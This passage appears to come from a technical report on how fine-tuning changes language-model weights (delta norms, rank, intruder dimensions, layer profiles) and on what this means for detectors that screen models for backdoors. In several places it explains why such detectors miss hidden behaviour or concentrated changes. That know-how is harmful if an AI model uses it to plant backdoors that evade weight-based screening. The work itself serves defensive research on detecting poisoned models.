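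Changing the optimiser can make the delta larger or smaller. Muon is a newer optimiser that gives all directions of a matrix's update about the same strength. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares it with Adam by cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity between the fine-tuned and base weights). After full fine-tuning on maths and code, Muon's cosine distance was 5.6–7.4 times Adam's. Since the relative delta norm grows with the square root of cosine distance, Muon's deltas were about 2.4–2.7 times as large. Muon's deltas were 13–19% smaller than Adam's on commonsense questions, and they were also smaller in LoRA adapters for maths and code.

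*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) also finds that the two optimisers change weights in very different patterns. But neither optimiser consistently caused more forgetting, and the change in output probabilities predicted forgetting better than the size of the weight change did.

### Why adapters follow a different rule

A LoRA adapter's delta is (α/r)BA, and Adam moves the entries of B and A, not the entries of the delta. B starts at zero, so its entries have a typical size of b = η√T after T random steps. A starts with random entries of typical size a. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products, so if the entries are independent, an entry of the delta has a typical size of

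(α/r) · √r · ab = αab/√r.

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the usual initialisation gives a ≈ 0.009. If an adapter with α = 32 and r = 16 is trained with η = 0.0002 and T = 1,000, b is 0.0063 and the delta's entries are about 0.00045, a relative norm of 2.3%. Including the change in A raises this to 2.8%. Developers generally train adapters with higher learning rates than full models, and full fine-tuning gives a similar relative norm with a learning rate twenty times lower.

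Doubling the learning rate η doubles the size of an adapter's delta while A is still close to its starting values and only B grows. Once both matrices have moved far from their starting values, it quadruples the delta.

The constant α matters just as much. Because Adam's updates don't depend on the overall size of the gradient, B and A move about as far early in training whatever α is, so doubling α doubles the delta. Some developers keep α fixed when they change the rank, and others set α to twice the rank. Going from rank 16 to rank 64 halves the delta under the first convention and doubles it under the second. A detector that compares adapters by norm is therefore partly measuring differences in how developers set α and the rank.

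### More data can mean a larger or a smaller delta

Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, trained adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion on sets of one to six images, keeping every other setting fixed. The norm of the delta fell as the number of images rose. The paper attributes this to overfitting, which happens faster on small sets. The result also fits the random-walk model, because an adapter trained on the same image at every step gets similar gradients each time, so more of its steps point in similar directions.

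The relation was regular enough for a method called DSiRe to infer dataset size from an adapter's weights. DSiRe describes each layer of an adapter by its singular values. For each layer of an unknown adapter, it finds the most similar layer among adapters with known dataset sizes and counts that adapter's dataset size as one vote. It then predicts the size with the most votes. The first two rows below each have six possible sizes and the last has five, so random guessing would be right 17–20% of the time.

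| Possible number of training images | Accuracy from singular values | Accuracy from norms alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 69.3% | 65.3% |
| 1 to 50 | 86.1% | 85.3% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 91.9% | 86.5% |

In the first two ranges, the norm alone is nearly as informative as the full list of singular values. But both methods were trained on adapters made with nearly the same recipe as the test adapters. When Salama and colleagues varied the recipe in the 1–50 range, random seeds lowered accuracy by about four points and a different batch size lowered it by about five. Adding mirror images to the training data reduced accuracy to 59.7%, although the number of original images was the same.

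For language models, a larger dataset often produces a larger delta, because developers usually fix the number of epochs rather than the number of steps. With three epochs and batches of 32, a dataset of 1,000 examples gives 94 steps, while one of 100,000 gives 9,375. At the same learning rate, the second delta would be about ten times as large by the η√T estimate (learning rate times the square root of the number of steps). A large norm can come from a handful of examples repeated many times or from a very large dataset, and a detector can't distinguish the two without the training recipe.

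*Extracting information from fine-tuned weights*, a workshop abstract, also finds that fine-tuned weights contain information about the training data, and that one can sometimes predict the final weights from a partly fine-tuned model. Such a prediction can capture only the consistent part of the weights' movement, because the remaining random steps are unpredictable.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining produces the largest benign deltas. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changed weights by less than 0.002, while continued pretraining could change them by around 0.03.

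Their clearest example is WizardCoder-Python-13B, a code-writing model. Its direct parent is CodeLlama-13b-Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of mostly code. Most of WizardCoder's weights differ from CodeLlama's by no more than 0.0002, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Yu and colleagues call this a difference of several orders of magnitude, but the values they report differ by a factor of about 50, which is less than two orders of magnitude. A defender who subtracts the original ancestor instead of the direct parent will mostly measure the effect of Meta's training.

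WizardCoder's delta from its parent was also unusually small. The other 13-billion-parameter fine-tunes in the comparison, all ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same period, had changes of up to 0.002, ten times WizardCoder's range.

Deng and colleagues report average weight changes for four maths models built on Llama-2-7B. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes the changes follow a bell curve and the base weights have a standard deviation of 0.02.

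| Model | Mean absolute change per weight | Approximate relative delta norm |
|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | 0.00040 | 2.5% |
| MetaMath-7B | 0.00072 | 4.5% |
| Abel-7B | 0.00073 | 4.6% |
| MetaMath-llema-7B | 0.017 | 107% |

MetaMath-7B and MetaMath-llema-7B were fine-tuned on the same maths questions, so almost all of the 24-fold difference between their deltas comes from continued pretraining. Deng and colleagues attribute the larger delta to the questions plus a large collection of mathematical text. But Llemma, the base model for MetaMath-llema-7B, started from Code Llama and not directly from Llama 2. The larger delta therefore also includes the effect of the 500 billion tokens Meta used to turn Llama 2 into Code Llama.

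A delta of this size is plausible for such a long run. Suppose each batch contained 4 million tokens, giving 125,000 steps, and the learning rate fell from 0.0001 to zero on a cosine schedule. Then η√T, multiplied by 0.61 to account for the decay, is about 0.022, close to the root-mean-square change that the table implies for MetaMath-llema-7B.

The newer Qwen2.5 code and maths models that Altaf measured fit the same pattern. Unrelated models differ by only about 141%, so heavy continued pretraining makes a model differ from its base by most of the amount that an unrelated model would.

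Both groups measured deltas because they wanted to compress them. Yu and colleagues' method, DARE, deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, which adds noise in proportion to the delta's size. It can remove 90% of an ordinary delta with little damage. But when Yu and colleagues removed only 10% of WizardCoder's delta from Llama 2, the model's score on a set of programming problems fell from 63.4% to zero. Deleting random changes to disable a backdoor would do the same damage to any model whose delta comes from extensive further pretraining.

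### How closely one recipe repeats itself

Repeating a fine-tuning recipe gives almost exactly the same delta norm. Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, fine-tuned CLIP on a standard image collection 50 times, changing only the random seed, which controls the order of the images and the random distortions applied to them. In each layer, the delta's norm and the angle between any two deltas barely varied. The models' distance from their common average was 13.133, with a standard deviation of 0.004, or 0.03%.

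A norm adds up millions of squared changes, so random differences in individual entries average out. If the 16.8 million entries of a 4096 × 4096 delta were independent draws from the same bell curve, the norm would vary by only about 0.02% from one such delta to the next.

The individual entries were far less repeatable. Jang and colleagues describe each run's delta as a part common to all runs plus a part specific to that run, with the run-specific parts at right angles to one another and to the common part. If so, averaging N runs leaves the common part unchanged and shrinks the run-specific part by a factor of √N. In their experiment, the centre was an average of 50 runs, so the expected distance of an N-run average from it is r√(1/N − 1/50), where r is the norm of one run-specific part. With r fitted to the single runs, the formula predicts distances of 9.19, 7.43 and 5.63 for averages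 of two, three and five models. The measured distances were 9.192, 7.439 and 5.633.

Khan and colleagues found a similar split in a model that reads text. They trained Laya four times with the plain recipe and different seeds. The deltas had an average cosine similarity of 0.42. When run-specific parts are at right angles, that cosine equals the common part's share of the squared norm, so 42% was common and 58% was specific to the run. The model predicts a distance between runs of

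√(2 × 0.58) × 6.34 = 6.83,

and the six measured distances were between 6.61 and 6.82.

Two benign runs of the same recipe were thus slightly further from each other than the measured run was from the base (6.34). A defender can't expect a smaller delta from subtracting a known clean fine-tune instead of the base model, because this removes the common part but adds the clean fine-tune's own noise. In the earlier formula, a common share of 42% after about 1,400 steps corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.02, so about 2% of a typical step was consistent.

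Most of what the deltas shared had little to do with the particular recipe. Khan and colleagues also trained variants with extra examples, such as questions with renamed answer options or texts padded with filler. Across all the models, the average cosine between deltas was 0.41, almost the same as among seeds of one recipe. The plain and modified runs shared most of their training rows, and training on those rows produced most of what their deltas had in common.

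The distances between the ten models compared were all between about 6.5 and 7.8, whatever the recipe. Three variants trained on 27% more examples were 8–11% further from the plain model than a model trained with another seed was. With four epochs, the additional examples also meant more training steps. If run-specific noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, the extra steps alone would add about 6% to the distance, so longer training would account for more of the extra distance than the new material does.

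A variant's own recipe changed the weights very little. Khan and colleagues subtracted a plain run from a renamed-options run, then did the same with other seeds. The cosine between these differences was 0.04, and a second recipe gave 0.02. From these values they estimated that only about 3% of the squared norm came from the recipe and the rest from seed noise. Even 3% may be too high, because a control that paired two different recipes also gave 0.02. Yet on a test with swapped option names, the renamed-options models answered 82–86% of questions correctly, compared with 36–45% for the three extra plain runs. A large change in behaviour can therefore occupy a very small part of the delta, which also makes hidden behaviour harder to detect.

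Because norms repeat so closely within one recipe, a detector calibrated on a single recipe can flag benign fine-tunes. If the norm's standard deviation across the reference set is only 0.03% of its mean, an honest developer's delta that is 1% larger than the mean gets a z-score of 33. *Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same contrast in image models, where fine-tunes made under one fixed protocol had similar norms, while those from diverse tasks and protocols had very unequal ones. Adding fifty more seeds to the single-recipe reference set would only make the estimate of its small standard deviation more precise. To learn how much benign norms vary, the defender has to vary the learning rate, the number of steps and the data.

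## How full fine-tuning and adapters differ in rank and spectrum

The spectra (lists of singular values) of benign deltas differ most between LoRA adapters and full fine-tunes. A rank-16 adapter changes a matrix along at most 16 directions, while a full fine-tune usually changes it along thousands, though the change may be much larger along a few of them.

### Where the rank cap comes from

The product BA is a sum of r simple pieces,

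BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b_r a_rᵀ,

where bᵢ is a column of B and aᵢᵀ is the matching row of A. Whatever the input, the output is a mixture of the r columns of B. The delta therefore has at most r nonzero singular values. Training changes the columns and rows but never adds any.

In full fine-tuning, the gradient for a matrix is also a sum of such pieces, but with one for every token in the batch. Sixteen texts of 1,000 tokens give 16,000 pieces, more than enough to cover all 4,096 directions of a 4096 × 4096 matrix. Many pieces overlap, so the matrix changes much more in some directions than in others, but nothing forces the change in those other directions to be zero.

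The difference appears at the first step. Under plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning changes the matrix by −ηG, where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient. Shuttleworth and colleagues derive the corresponding LoRA step, which simplifies to

−η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀.

A₀ is the random starting value of A. Multiplying by A₀ᵀA₀ discards the part of the gradient that acts outside r random input directions. Later steps also train A, so the directions can change, but there are never more than r of them.

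### How settings and variants change what an observer sees

An adapter's update is rarely spread evenly across the rank it is allowed. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured effective rank in RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning gave effective ranks above 400. LoRA with r = 768, high enough not to limit the rank of updates to most of the model's matrices, gave effective ranks above 100 when α was 2r but below 50 when α was 8. One reason for the unevenness is that multiplying B and A widens the gaps between strong and weak directions. If one direction is twice as strong as another in both matrices, and the directions line up, it is four times as strong in the product.

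Changing α after training multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so the stable and effective ranks stay the same. Changing it before training affects how B and A develop, which is why the two settings of α gave such different effective ranks.

Developers also choose *target modules*, the matrices that receive an adapter. Early LoRA users usually adapted only the query and value matrices in each layer's attention block. In a 32-layer Llama model with seven large matrices per layer, that leaves 160 of 224 deltas at exactly zero, so a detector that reads one fixed matrix may find no change in a benign adapter. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) recommends adapting all seven, which most developers now do.

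Some LoRA variants break the simple rule that the delta is (α/r)BA:

- AdaLoRA distributes rank unevenly, giving more to the matrices that seem most important during training. One adapter can then have several different ranks.
- DoRA also rescales each column of the adapted matrix. If D is the diagonal matrix of scaling factors, the delta is W(D − I) + (α/r)BAD. The first term can have full rank, and if the factors differ from 1 by about 0.5%, that term alone has a relative norm of about 0.5%.
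- PiSSA starts B and A from the strongest directions of the base matrix and subtracts their starting product from the frozen weights. The true delta is BA − B₀A₀ (with any scaling constant absorbed into the factors), so its rank can reach 2r.

A defender who multiplies out BA and ignores the adapter's configuration file will get the wrong delta for DoRA and PiSSA.

### Intruder dimensions

Adding an adapter to the base weights can create a strong new direction in the combined matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call this an *intruder dimension*, defined as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix is below a chosen threshold. They searched the ten strongest directions of each matrix and found intruder dimensions in Llama-2-7B adapters at ranks up to at least 256, but almost never in full fine-tunes. Four LoRA variants,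 including AdaLoRA and PiSSA, had them too.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an added direction must be before it becomes an intruder. A weak one only tilts the existing singular vectors slightly. Above a critical strength θ, it produces a singular vector of its own. For a square n × n matrix whose singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, their formula reduces to

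1/θ = (1/n) Σ z / (z² − σᵢ²),

where z is a number slightly larger than σ₁. The formula assumes that the added direction is unrelated to the base's own directions.

A 4096 × 4096 base matrix that resembles noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a largest singular value of 2.56, and the threshold θ is half of that, 1.28. A delta with one direction reaches the threshold at a relative norm of about 1.6%. A delta with sixteen equally strong directions reaches it only at about 6.2%, because the directions share the norm. Real base matrices have a few unusually large singular values, so their thresholds vary more than this example suggests.

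Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 9,840 matrices from 18 adapters, and 82% of its predictions were within a factor of two. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because predicting each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices did about as well, at 83%. However, that method requires measuring the adapter first, and it gives the same prediction for every matrix in the adapter. The formula separated matrices with intruders from those without at an average AUC of 0.89.

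They also counted intruders in adapters for Mistral-7B. All of these were benign, trained for 1,000 steps with α = 2r.

| What varied | Settings | Share of matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Rank (learning rate 0.0002, maths) | 8, 32, 64, 128, 256 | 49%, 61%, 66%, 75%, 91% |
| Learning rate (rank 256, maths) | 0.000025, 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0008 | 0%, 3%, 27%, 91%, 100% |
| Task (rank 256) | maths, code, chat, summarisation | 91%, 79%, 68%, 61% |
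| Variant (rank 64, maths) | LoRA, DoRA, rsLoRA | 66%, 64%, 96% |

rsLoRA divides α by √r instead of r, so at rank 64 and the same α its scaling constant is eight times as large. The choice of base model matters as much as any of these settings. With the same rank-256 recipe, 91% of Mistral's matrices had intruders, compared with 8–17% for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and none for OLMo-2-7B.

In this table, higher ranks produce more intruders, but Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer at high ranks. The learning rate probably explains the difference. In their RoBERTa experiments, they held α times the learning rate constant, so with α = 2r the learning rate fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. Xie and Alanwar used 0.0002 at every rank. A higher rank therefore doesn't reliably mean more or fewer intruders.

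The number of intruders is also a poor measure of their strength. *VeFA* (2025) reports that a layer can have a moderate number of intruders that carry a large part of the update, or many that carry a small part. Its RoBERTa adapters had more intruders on three tasks than on three others, probably because training on the first three started from a model already fine-tuned on another task.

Full fine-tunes have so few intruders because their change is spread over many directions. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps. The deltas covered about 385 and 345 directions, respectively, as measured by the participation ratio, which is higher when directions share the change more evenly. The strongest new direction was typically less than 1% of the critical strength, and at most 0.5% of the matrices had an intruder.

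They then built artificial deltas of equal norm. A delta concentrated in one random direction produced intruders at the predicted strength, and spreading it over sixteen random directions tripled the strength required. When they aligned the delta with the base model's strongest directions, no intruder appeared at any strength. A search only for new directions can therefore miss a large, concentrated change.

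Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, seem to contradict the result for full fine-tuning. They fully fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on commonsense questions and found that the top singular vectors before and after were nearly orthogonal. But they compared each new vector only with the old vector in the same position when ordered by singular value. Suppose two directions have singular values of 10.0 and 9.9, and training raises the second to 10.1. The directions swap places, and both comparisons give a cosine of zero even though neither direction has changed. Shuttleworth and colleagues avoid this by comparing each new vector with all the old ones. Reordering probably explains at least part of the disagreement, since Xie and Alanwar found that the gaps between the top singular values of real models are very small.

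### The rank of full fine-tunes

Early work suggested that full fine-tuning deltas were low-rank. In *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023) tracked the singular values of deltas while training RoBERTa-Large on language-understanding tasks. A few directions soon became much stronger than the rest, and the delta's effective rank was far below that of the base weights. The size of this gap varied unpredictably across tasks and attention matrices, even between matrices in the same layer.

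A year later, Biderman and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for Llama-2-7B. They continued pretraining the model on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and counted the directions needed to account for 90% of each delta's squared norm. After 250 million tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times a typical adapter's rank, and it kept rising with more training.

Biderman and colleagues examined one 4096 × 4096 query matrix. The base matrix needed about 2,000 directions to explain 90% of its variance, and the delta's spectrum had a similar shape. A pure-noise matrix of that size would need about 2,090. By this measure the delta is close to noise, but the measure, like effective rank, is insensitive to a few strong directions. The researchers warn that they analysed only continued pretraining, and that instruction tuning might give lower ranks.

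Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) partly answered that question in *BitDelta*. They found that the delta between Llama-2-7B and Vicuna, a chat model fully fine-tuned from it, was also fairly high-rank. Altaf (2026) measured instruction-tuned releases more precisely and found stable ranks from 3.9% to 28% of full rank, compared with 25% for noise in a square matrix. Ordinary full fine-tunes thus range from moderately concentrated to about as diffuse as noise.

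The plain rank, which counts every nonzero singular value, is much less informative. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) reports deltas for four models after full-parameter preference training or reinforcement learning. The deltas had 99.2–99.8% of the maximum possible rank, even though most entries had not changed. But bf16 rounding can produce nearly full rank by itself, even in a merged rank-16 adapter, so a plain rank near the maximum doesn't show that training used all those directions.

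### The spectra of preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tracked the spectrum of a rank-64 adapter during preference tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The largest singular value grew twelvefold between steps 31 and 837, from 0.0014 to 0.0170. Over the same steps, the median effective rank across the model's matrices fell from 43.6 to 41.5, then rose to 42.0. The adapter developed a few dominant directions while the weaker ones remained, which barely changed its effective rank.

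The same pattern appeared in all 12 combinations of model, algorithm and training data tested, including those with 8-billion-parameter models and reinforcement learning. All the experiments used adapters, so they don't show how full-parameter preference tuning affects the spectrum.

Zhang and colleagues next took two adapters, one trained mostly on short, direct tasks and the other mostly on tasks that need several steps. They split each adapter into a "head", its 16 strongest directions, and a "tail", the remaining 48, and loaded each part into the base model separately. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test questions and on questions designed to catch shortcuts.

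| Part loaded | Direct: ordinary | Direct: shortcut test | Multi-step: ordinary | Multi-step: shortcut test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.1% | 32.9% | 16.1% | 32.9% |
| Whole adapter | 22.6% | 50.6% | 21.0% | 46.0% |
| Head only | 0.7% | 21.2% | 2.6% | 45.4% |
| Tail only | 15.7% | 31.9% | 15.9% | 29.9% |

The tail alone left the base model almost unchanged. The head alone, which contains the strong directions, had a large effect, but it matched the whole adapter only on the multi-step adapter's shortcut test. On ordinary questions, it made the model much worse than no adapter. Strong directions can therefore account for most of the change in behaviour but still not be enough to reproduce what the model learned.

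### Reconciling low-rank and high-rank results

"Fine-tuning is low-rank" can mean that a low-rank solution exists, which doesn't imply that full fine-tuning finds it. LoRA shows that such a solution exists for many tasks. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments with code instructions, a rank-256 adapter solved 49.8% of a set of programming problems and full fine-tuning solved 49.7%. After continued pretraining, where there was more to learn, the best adapter reached 22.4% and full fine-tuning 26.3%.

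A better test of the full delta is to delete its weaker directions and measure how well the model still performs. Ryu and colleagues did this with RoBERTa-Large, whose attention matrices have 1,024 possible directions. The full fine-tunes averaged 89.4 points over eight tasks. Keeping only 8 directions per matrix gave 86.2, keeping 32 gave 88.2 and keeping 256 gave 89.1. They left the new classifier layers intact, which probably kept these scores higher. The largest losses were on two tasks with much longer training, where accuracy with 8 directions fell by about six points.

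Truncating the delta does more harm in chat models. Liu and colleagues compared truncation with their own compression method, BitDelta, which keeps the sign of each entry in the delta but gives all entries in a matrix the same magnitude. If the changes follow a bell curve, this keeps 64% of the squared norm and spreads it over all directions. The results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat before further calibration.

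| Version of the delta | Truthfulness test | School mathematics | Chat quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0 | 13.6 | not measured |
| Full delta | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Signs and one constant | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| 128 strongest directions | 43.9 | 17.8 | 5.68 |
| 16 strongest directions | 42.6 | 7.1 | 4.73 |

Keeping 16 directions recovered more than half of the gain in truthfulness but left the model worse at mathematics than the base model. Keeping 128, only 3% of those available, brought the mathematics score close to that of the sign version. Liu and colleagues conclude that low-rank truncation fails, but their strongest evidence comes after calibration, a brief retraining step. Calibration raised the sign version's mathematics score to 20.2 and lowered the rank-128 version's to 11.8.

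When a model is fine-tuned on a narrow task, a few singular directions of the weight delta can account for most of the functional change, while a long tail of smaller ones accounts for much of the norm. Much of that tail probably comes from random optimiser movement, which adds to the norm without consistently improving the model. For a chat model trained on many skills, useful changes extend much further down the list of singular values. The early low-rank results and the later high-rank ones differ mostly in how broad the training was and in whether researchers measured the model's capabilities or the distribution of the delta's norm.

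### Consequences for a detector

A concentrated spectrum is normal for a small adapter and for a model trained on one narrow task, so low rank alone is not evidence of a backdoor. If a detector's reference set contains only rank-64 adapters, with an average effective rank of 42 and a standard deviation of 2, a benign rank-16 adapter will have a z-score of at most −13, because its effective rank cannot exceed 16. In tests of published detectors, thresholds set at one rank have sometimes failed at another.

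New dominant directions are not suspicious in an adapter either. A rule that flagged any model with an intruder dimension would flag many of the benign Mistral adapters in the table above, but might rarely flag OLMo-2 adapters. The defender therefore needs benign adapters for the same base model, with similar ranks and scaling constants.

Putting adapters and full fine-tunes into one reference set doesn't solve the problem, because it hides differences that are obvious within one type. If half the set has an effective rank of 16 and the other half about 3,000, the mean and standard deviation are both about 1,500. A full fine-tune with an effective rank of 500 would then have a z-score of −0.7. Among full fine-tunes alone, with a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 300, the same model would have a z-score of −8.3.

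Many uploaders merge adapters into full-size weights, so singular values are a safer way to sort the models than file size. In the earlier example of a rank-16 adapter merged and saved in bf16, the sixteen real singular values are about 0.102, while rounding produces none above about 0.004. The sharp drop after the sixteenth value identifies the model as a merged adapter, even though its plain rank is nearly full.

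Merges of several adapters are harder to classify by rank. Liu and colleagues found that, of 2,307 models on a public leaderboard, fewer than 20% reported using LoRA alone. Most of the others were full fine-tunes or merges, including merges of several LoRA models. Combining four rank-16 adapters can give a delta of rank 64, and combining an adapter with a full fine-tune removes the limit on rank. To judge such models, a defender also needs benign merges in the reference set.

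## Which layers, modules and entries change

Norm and rank measure how much a matrix changed and along how many directions, but not where in the model the changes are. Some fine-tunes change every layer about equally, while others change only a few matrices or leave most entries unchanged. Ordinary training choices produce many of these uneven patterns, which can look like tampering.

### Building a layer profile

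A layer of a Llama-type model has seven large matrices. The query, key, value and output matrices form the attention block, which moves information between tokens. The gate, up and down matrices form the MLP block, which processes each token separately. A layer profile gives one number for each matrix or layer, and its shape depends on what the defender divides those numbers by.

The table uses invented but plausible values for three matrices with the shapes found in Llama-3.1-8B. "Typical" means root-mean-square.

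| Matrix | Shape | Typical base weight | Typical change | Delta norm | Relative delta norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1024 × 4096 | 0.03 | 0.00015 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| Output | 4096 × 4096 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.41 | 1.0% |
| Gate | 14336 × 4096 | 0.02 | 0.00008 | 0.61 | 0.4% |

The gate matrix changed most by raw norm, because it has 14 times as many entries as the key matrix. The key matrix had the largest typical change per entry, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. The output matrix changed most relative to its base norm, because its weights were small to begin with. A defender can make any of the three matrices look unusual by choosing the measure.

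The layers of one model usually have the same shapes, so matrix size mostly distorts comparisons between matrices, while base norms also distort comparisons between layers. For a whole layer, the relative change is

√(Σ‖ΔW‖²) / √(Σ‖W‖²),

where the sums run over its matrices. The MLP matrices hold 81% of the entries in a Llama-3.1-8B layer, so they would contribute 81% of the squared delta norm if every entry changed equally. Because some poisoned adapters have enlarged MLP norms, it's safer to profile the two blocks separately.

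Dividing each layer's relative change by the model's average removes much of the effect of learning rate and training length, leaving how the change is distributed across layers. Frozen layers lower that average, which raises the scores of the trained layers. If a developer trains 8 of 32 layers equally and freezes the rest, each trained layer scores 4, although it may have changed no more than usual.

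### Adapters and early layers

*NormTune* compares how much each layer changes under full fine-tuning, LoRA and two other adapter methods. After training on difficult reasoning problems, the adapters changed the model much less than full fine-tuning did, and the gap was widest in the early layers. This held even at rank 256. On commonsense questions and on summarising long government reports, rank-8 adapters did not change the early layers markedly less than full fine-tuning did.

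*NormTune* adds up absolute changes without dividing by the base weights, which affects any claim that an early layer changed less than a late one. The comparison between methods is unaffected, because both deltas for a given layer would be divided by the same number.

The proposed cause is a conflict between two kinds of token. In the early layers, gradients from words that mark turns in the reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", partly opposed those from ordinary words, so the combined gradient was weaker. But Adam's step size depends little on the size of the gradient, so a weaker gradient doesn't by itself mean a smaller step. The conflict would have to make the direction of successive steps less consistent, and the reported measurements don't establish that.

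*NormTune* trains an adapter for 30 steps, finds the layers that changed least and raises their learning rates for the main training run. With this adjustment, rank-8 LoRA scored about 24 points higher on average across four reasoning tests. Benign adapters trained on the same data can therefore differ in how much their early layers change, depending on whether the developer used such a method.

### Which matrices and how many entries

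*TopoTuner* counts the entries that changed by more than 0.000001 in three models trained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The LoRA adapters covered only the four attention matrices in each layer. The last column is calculated from the models' published shapes.

| Model | Changed by full fine-tuning | Changed by LoRA | Share of the model in attention matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.63% | 18.41% | 18.4% |
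| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.54% | 16.70% | 16.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.46% | 18.49% | 18.5% |

The adapters changed almost every entry in the matrices they covered and no other weights. For Llama and Mistral, counting changed entries across the whole model makes the adapter look sparser than the full fine-tune, even though the adapter changes a much larger share of the entries in each matrix it covers. The count is informative only if the defender makes it separately for each matrix.

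The shares of entries changed by full fine-tuning are surprisingly low for six epochs, or about 2,800 steps. The training settings list bf16 precision, which could explain this if the weights themselves were stored in bf16. Steps at Llama's learning rate of 0.00002 would then be too small to change any weight larger than about 0.005 to 0.01. In a matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, only 20–39% of entries would be small enough to change, a range that includes Llama's 27.54%. Mistral's share was higher despite a learning rate a quarter of Llama's, which would make sense if its base weights are several times smaller.

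The attention matrices that change most also depend on the base model. *TopoTuner* ranks them by average relative change per entry, the measure that near-zero base weights can inflate. On GSM8K, 28 of the 30 most-changed attention matrices in Llama were value or output matrices, while all 30 in Qwen were key or query matrices. Mistral was mixed on GSM8K but resembled Llama on the other three datasets. A detector calibrated on Llama's small key-matrix changes would therefore flag benign Qwen fine-tunes.

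### Embeddings, the output head and normalisation weights

A row of the input embedding matrix receives a gradient only if its token appears in the training text, so a fine-tune on English tax law may leave the rows for Thai characters untouched. Training on a new language concentrates the change in rows that other fine-tunes rarely change. If 5% of the rows change by 10% each and the rest don't change, the whole matrix has a relative delta norm of only about 2.2%, so a defender needs to check individual rows as well as the whole matrix.

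New tokens produce the largest changes in embedding rows. Developers often add tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's, or start using reserved tokens that the base model never learned. The rows for these tokens can change completely while neighbouring rows stay the same. A backdoor with a rare trigger word might produce a similar pattern, so the defender should check which tokens the changed rows belong to.

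The *output head* turns the model's final internal state into a score for every token. Raising the probability of one token lowers the others, so every row of the head receives some gradient, and the Adam optimizer can turn even a small gradient into a noticeable weight change. Some models use the same matrix for embeddings and output, so training them can change the embeddings of tokens that never appear in the data.

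In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the embeddings, the output head and the layers between them changed in public 7-billion-parameter models. In the supervised fine-tunes, the embeddings hardly changed but the output head changed substantially. After reinforcement learning, neither changed much, and most changes were in the layers between them. They attribute the output head's larger change in supervised fine-tunes to training on fixed target answers. The lower learning rates common in reinforcement learning may also contribute to the difference.

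Normalisation weights, which rescale each coordinate of the model's internal state, barely changed under either method. Rounding is enough to explain this wherever the weights are close to 1, because bf16 discards changes smaller than about 0.002 to weights of that size. At a learning rate of 0.000001, even 1,000 steps in the same direction would add up to only 0.001.

### Layers that developers freeze

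Developers also leave parts of a model unchanged on purpose, to save memory or limit forgetting. *TopoTuner* uses one fine-tuning run to choose which matrices to freeze in later ones. For Llama, it trains only the value and output matrices, except for three of each, which it freezes. The resulting model scored 95.98% on a sentiment test, compared with 96.10% for full fine-tuning, while changing 2% of all entries. The gap was larger on film reviews, at 83.6% against 90.7%.

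Other benign training choices produce different patterns of change. Spectrum, a public tool, selects which matrices to train by their estimated signal-to-noise ratio, and in the *TopoTuner* experiments it trained about 16% of Llama's weights. *TopoTuner* also describes earlier work that froze the bottom quarter of the layers. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports reinforcement-learning runs that trained only a random subset of entries, and others that trained only the first and last layers. The sparser runs needed higher learning rates to match full training, so their deltas would have fewer but larger changes.

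Frozen matrices are usually easy to identify because all their entries are identical to the base model's. A weakly trained matrix normally has at least a few changed entries, unless rounding erased every change.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, in which they include preference tuning, left 68.5–96% of a model's entries unchanged, compared with 6–15% for supervised fine-tuning. The changed entries were scattered through nearly all the matrices, which is enough to explain the nearly full rank reported earlier. If 5% of the entries in a 4096 × 4096 matrix change at random positions, each row has about 205 changed entries, more than enough to make the rows independent.

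They proposed that training changes a small subnetwork and leaves the rest alone. To test this, they retrained two models from the start while freezing every entry outside the subnetwork. The new models matched or beat the originals on tests, and 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights agreed with the originals to within 0.00001. Much of that agreement was automatic, since both versions kept the frozen entries at or near their base values. But the test scores imply that the small changes outside the subnetwork weren't needed.

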